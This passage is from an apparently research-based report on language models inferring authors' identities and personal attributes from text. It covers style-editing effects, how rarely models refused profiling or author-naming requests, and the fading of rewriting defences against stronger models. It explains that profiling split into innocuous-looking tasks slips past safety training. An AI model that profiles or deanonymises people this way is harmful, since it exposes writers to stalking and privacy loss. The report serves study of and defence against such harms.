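People can only partly make a chatbot's draft sound like themselves by editing it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants' edited drafts were closer in style to one another than to each participant's own unassisted writing. Each person's edits were still distinctive, so heavy editing may restore some of the clues about the writer that the chatbot's draft would have hidden.

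Even light editing has side effects. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites research in which instructions to correct only the grammar still led to edits that changed the meaning of texts considerably, made them more formal and sharply reduced first-person expression. Yet edited texts look almost unchanged on a standard similarity score. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, 87% of the scores were above 0.95 out of 1. Such scores may miss losses that a writer would care about.

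### Refusals

Companies could protect people who take no precautions by having their models refuse to profile strangers. In 2023, Meta's models refused none of Staab and colleagues' requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Even Google's figure probably overstates how often its models refused on privacy grounds, because many of the refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

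Refusals were also rare when Desai and colleagues asked newer models to name authors in 2026. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but for less than 2% of texts. They sometimes answered that the author was "anonymous", usually because they had too little evidence. Fable 5.2 either refused or answered "anonymous" for 6.9% of texts, and Opus 5.5 did so for 6.0%. Only 50 of Fable 5.2's 162 refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person. The 2023 requests were for attributes rather than names, so the figures don't show whether refusals have become more or less common.

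A model can refuse a harmful request only if the request looks harmful. Yan and colleagues point out that requests to infer someone's attributes look harmless and don't trigger the safety training that blocks requests for bomb-making instructions. Profiling can also consist of several ordinary tasks, such as summarising posts and comparing two descriptions. A historian might ask who wrote an unsigned letter, or a forum moderator might ask whether two accounts belong to the same troublemaker, and the request alone rarely reveals whether the person asking is a stalker.

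Refusing all such requests would block these legitimate uses. It would also disable the best rewriting defences, which need a model to infer the writer's attributes before hiding them.

### Defences against future models

A defence that works against one model may fail against another. In the SynthPAI tests, Llama 2 7B correctly inferred 24.6% of attributes after TRACE had rewritten the comments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly inferred 34.7% from the same rewrites. A writer who had tested the rewrites only against Llama would have underestimated the risk. Staab and colleagues warn that their method can't guarantee anonymity against a more capable attacker, or one with background knowledge about the writer.

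The paraphrasing results may already overstate how well writers are protected, because they tested only Opus 5.5 and Argon as attackers, and Fable 5.2 recognises more authors than either from unaltered text.

A post that is safe on its own can reveal personal information when combined with the same person's other posts, including ones they haven't written yet. Writers can test a post only against the models available when they publish it, but anyone who keeps a copy can analyze it with later models.
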